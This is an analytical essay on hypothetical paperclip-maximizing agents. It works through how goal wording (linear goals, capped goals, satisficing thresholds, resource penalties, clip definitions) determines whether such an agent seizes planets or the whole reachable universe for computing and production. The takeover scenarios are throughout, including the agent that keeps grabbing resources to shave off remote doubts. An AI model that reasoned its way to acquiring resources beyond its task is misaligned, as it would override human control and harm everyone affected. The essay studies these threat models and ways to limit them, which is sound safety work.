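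The agent would also have reason to think about durability, because a clip that lasts twice as long is as good as two clips. The physicist Freeman Dyson estimated in 1979 that even cold, solid matter would flow like a liquid over about 10<sup>65</sup> years, because its atoms can tunnel past one another. Extending the life of a clip from 10<sup>15</sup> years to 10<sup>65</sup> would multiply its value by 10<sup>50</sup>, far more than the agent could gain by making clips smaller. The limit would be lower if protons decay, and experiments show only that they last longer than about 10<sup>34</sup> years on average.

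But if the agent has to keep repairing its clips from a fixed store of fuel, the share formula applies to energy again, with ε now measuring how much further thought reduces the energy needed for repairs. An agent maximizing clip-seconds therefore loses little by borrowing matter for thinking but a lot by using energy for it.

An agent that cares less about later clips would think much less. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons an unopposed superintelligence might not develop a technology, but even a modest rate has a large effect. The agent that had to finish planning before it expanded stopped planning after about 71,000 years. Its best design after *t* years of thought wasted a fraction 1/*t* of its material. If it valued each year's clips 1 percent less than the previous year's, it would stop planning after about ten years.

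### Stopping at a million clips

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. A million office clips weigh a tonne, which is less than one part in 10<sup>21</sup> of the Earth's mass. It seems the agent would make the clips and stop.

Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent with the goal of making a million paperclips wouldn't stop once it had made them. John Danaher explains the argument in a summary published by the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics. The agent can know how many clips it has made only through its senses and memory, which might be wrong. If it reasons properly about probability, it will never put the chance that it has failed at exactly zero. It should therefore keep making clips to reduce that chance, and Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might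 have failed.

The expected value of this goal is the probability that the agent has succeeded. If each clip has a 1 percent chance of being too badly made to count, the agent needs about 1,010,100 clips for an even chance of a million good ones. Another 1,200 clips, weighing 1.2 kilograms, reduce the chance of falling short to less than 10<sup>−30</sup>. Guarding against random defects therefore takes very few resources.

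Spare clips don't protect the agent from a mistake that affects all of them, such as a faulty counter, a false memory or the wrong idea of what a paperclip is. Counting again by the same method would repeat the mistake, so the agent has to think of new methods. Suppose it starts with one chance in a million of such a mistake, and each new method would catch 999 out of 1,000 of the mistakes that the earlier ones missed. After two new checks the chance of failure is 10<sup>−12</sup>, and after eight it is 10<sup>−30</sup>. A ninth check would add only about 10<sup>−30</sup> to the expected value, but the agent would still build a computer the size of a planet to run it, because it has no better use for the planet.

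The share spent on thinking also depends on how the cap is worded. If the goal is *exactly* a million clips, the agent can't make spare clips as insurance and has to inspect each one. If any number from 800,000 to 1.5 million will do, it can aim for the middle, and random defects hardly matter. In both cases, the agent still has doubts about its own senses and memory.

### Would an agent act on a doubt of 10<sup>−30</sup>?

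An agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips would keep checking them if checking used no resources. Bostrom made this argument in 2012 about an agent that wants 32 paperclips and keeps testing and re-testing them. He added the conditions that gathering more resources has no relevant downside for the agent and that no other action has a higher expected utility.

A formal model helps show why the argument depends on doubt. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions and gives an agent resources that determine what it can do in each. Extra resources only add options, so they never reduce the best result the agent can get. Some actions return the resources they use, as solar panels do when they produce more energy than it took to build them. The agent can take such actions in a region it cares nothing about without doing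 any worse.

However, the agent in this model knows what its actions will lead to, so if it had already reached a cap, taking the rest of the universe and leaving it alone would be equally good. An agent with even a little doubt about the results would have a reason to prefer taking it.

The size of the doubt does matter once the checks themselves carry risk. Suppose that building another computer has a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of causing an accident that destroys the clips for good. The agent would lose 10<sup>−20</sup> in probability of success to gain 10<sup>−30</sup>, so it shouldn't build the computer. Nobody could plausibly take apart a planet with less risk than that.

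Doing nothing is also risky, because an asteroid or a rival might destroy the clips. The agent would therefore deal with the largest risks first, and many of these call for guards and spare clips instead of computers. Keeping a complete spare set in each of a million star systems would take only a million tonnes of clips, leaving almost all of the agent's matter for checking. If defence against rivals used much more, computing would get a smaller share.

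The agent might also never get its doubt down to 10<sup>−30</sup>, because the chance of a flaw in its reasoning is surely larger than that. So is the chance that it lives in a simulation, a possibility Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might take seriously. A larger doubt gives the agent more reason to keep thinking, unless it is certain that more thought couldn't reduce the doubt.

An agent with a crude computer might stop checking because of a rounding error. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish 1 − 10<sup>−30</sup> from 1, because the closest number below 1 that it can store is about 1 − 10<sup>−16</sup>. An agent that stored its chance of success this way would see no benefit in another check. It would see the benefit and keep checking if it stored its chance of failure instead.

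Danaher wasn't sure what to make of Bostrom's argument, because it is hard to say what standard of plausibility we should apply to such remote possibilities. The arithmetic seems sound, but only for an agent whose goal consists solely of the cap.

### Rules for "good enough"

An obvious remedy is to let the agent stop once it is, say, 95 percent sure that it has met its goal. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an essay on agents that settle for a good enough result. His agent's target is an expected nine paperclips, which it reaches once it is 90 percent sure that it has built ten. It then has no reason to make more clips or keep counting the ones it has.

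The rule accepts any plan that reaches the target, including building a maximizer, which would easily exceed it. Bostrom similarly objects that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95 percent by a method people would find sensible. The rule removes the reason for endless checking but doesn't forbid it, so the share spent on thinking remains undetermined.

A small penalty for using resources works better in theory, because modest plans then score higher than enormous ones that would otherwise score the same. The table assumes the same checks as before, starting with a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

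| Goal | New checks before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 1 point for a million clips, nothing else | No limit |
| The same, minus 10<sup>−20</sup> points per check | 5 |
| The same, minus 10<sup>−10</sup> points per check | 2 |
| At least 95 percent sure of a million clips | None needed |

A penalty of a ten-billionth of a point therefore reduces the computing from nearly everything the agent can reach to two checks. A deadline also helps limit the computing, because if only the clips that exist at midnight count, nothing the agent does afterward can change the result. The agent might still use everything within reach before then.

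Readers of Bostrom's book proposed similar limits in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group discussion. One suggested a fixed energy allowance that would "(somehow)" include all the activity under the agent's control. Defining that activity is the hard part, since the agent could otherwise build a second machine and have it use energy outside the allowance. Another reader suggested limiting computing cycles, area and energy, and accepting any certainty between 89 and 95 percent. That reader added that Bostrom thinks such constraints would still be extremely hard to get right.

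### Goals that only computing can meet

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In Bostrom's version, the machine uses up the whole solar system.

Thinking is the only useful thing such an agent can do. The overhead could be small, since lifting hydrogen off the Sun takes about 0.03 percent of the energy the agent would get by fusing it into iron. Nearly all the energy would go to thinking, and most of the matter could be computers or fuel.

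Diminishing returns don't reduce the share that the Riemann agent spends on thinking. If it searched blindly for a proof, fusing an Earth's mass of hydrogen would give it enough energy for 10<sup>60</sup> bit deletions, so it could try every string of up to about 200 bits. A second Earth would let it try strings one bit longer. A paperclip maximizer would never use a planet for that, because it could make clips instead, but the Riemann agent has no other use for the planet.

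The search might end early. If the hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can show it. If it is true and has a proof, the agent can check the proof line by line. After that, like the agent with a million clips, it has nothing left to do except check again. If the hypothesis is true but has no proof, the agent might search until its energy runs out.

Calculating the decimals of pi, another of Bostrom's examples, seems just as intellectual but leads to a different result. Each digit counts equally, so the goal is linear, and the agent already knows how to produce digits. Running a known method counts as production, so the only thinking left is the search for a better one. For 10<sup>40</sup> digits, the best known methods take very roughly 10,000 steps per digit, and no method can take less than one. Once the agent had a nearly perfect algorithm and nearly perfect computers, it would have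 very little left to think about and would spend almost all its time computing digits.

### What counts as a paperclip

Even the goal "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify what counts as a paperclip. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or clips that are too flimsy to use, only 20 nanometres long, or in a simulated world. A 20-nanometre clip with the proportions of an office clip would contain about 2,400 iron atoms, so one gram of iron would make over 10<sup>18</sup> of them.

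If the goal allows smaller paperclips, the maximum yield is higher and the design problem is harder, so more thinking is justified. The yield is still limited, though. A commenter on *But what if we actually want to maximize paperclips* pointed out that you can work out what maximizing an object looks like from the limits on how small or stable it can be. Making tiny clips also uses energy that could have gone to thinking, because the agent has to control where so many atoms go.

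Petersen thinks programmers couldn't settle all these details in advance, so the agent would have to work some of them out for itself. That thinking may be worth very little. Suppose the agent believes there is a 1 percent chance that clips of 1,000 atoms count. A gram of carbon makes 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> of them, so the expected number that count is 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, compared with one office clip from the same gram. The agent should make tiny clips without investigating further, since finding out that they don't count would gain it only one clip per gram. This assumes that a clip is worth the same under either definition, which is debatable.

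If the goal counts only clips that have some chance of being used, the agent needs to leave some paper and some people to clip it. Petersen notes that this maximizer would be considerably less threatening. It could also make far fewer clips.

If simulated clips count toward the goal, computing becomes a way of making clips. If simulating a clip for one second takes 10<sup>9</sup> bit deletions, then at Landauer's minimum for room temperature, the energy released by making a one-gram iron clip could run about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> clip-seconds of simulation. The iron clip itself would add 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> clip-seconds if it lasted 10<sup>15</sup> years. The agent can make the real clip from the matter and use the released energy to run the simulations.

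Counting simulated clips could reduce the amount of thinking. An agent that counts only real clips may have no better use for its surplus energy than thought. An agent that also counts simulated clips can use that energy to make more clips, so thinking again gets a share of ε/(1 + ε). The second agent would fill the universe with computers, most of them repeating the same simulation.

The share spent on thinking changes again if the simulation doesn't have to run, so that a stored program counts for as many clips as it *would* produce. The agent would then look for the short program with the largest output. This is essentially the Busy Beaver game, and no general method finds the winner. Better programs would always be worth looking for, so thinking could take nearly all of the agent's matter and energy.

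### What the two positions take for granted

Yudkowsky predicts that the agent will mostly repeat its best method. This prediction fits a linear goal that has a settled definition of a paperclip, sets a minimum clip size and gives no credit for computation. It also depends on the agent having another use for the energy it saves by thinking less. His clip-seconds formula makes this more plausible, since the agent could use that energy to maintain its clips.

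Arun's rich world depends on clips that take steel, mines and a large industry to make. If a clip of 1,000 atoms counts, the agent could build it from almost any solid material and wouldn't need most of that industry. The broader claim that better methods always bring further gains requires that the agent can't reach a maximum yield, which is easier to believe if lifetime counts or if the definition has no minimum size. Bostrom's planet-sized computer doesn't support that claim, because it belongs to an agent with a capped goal. A linear maximizer that had stopped learning anything useful would turn the same computer into paperclips.
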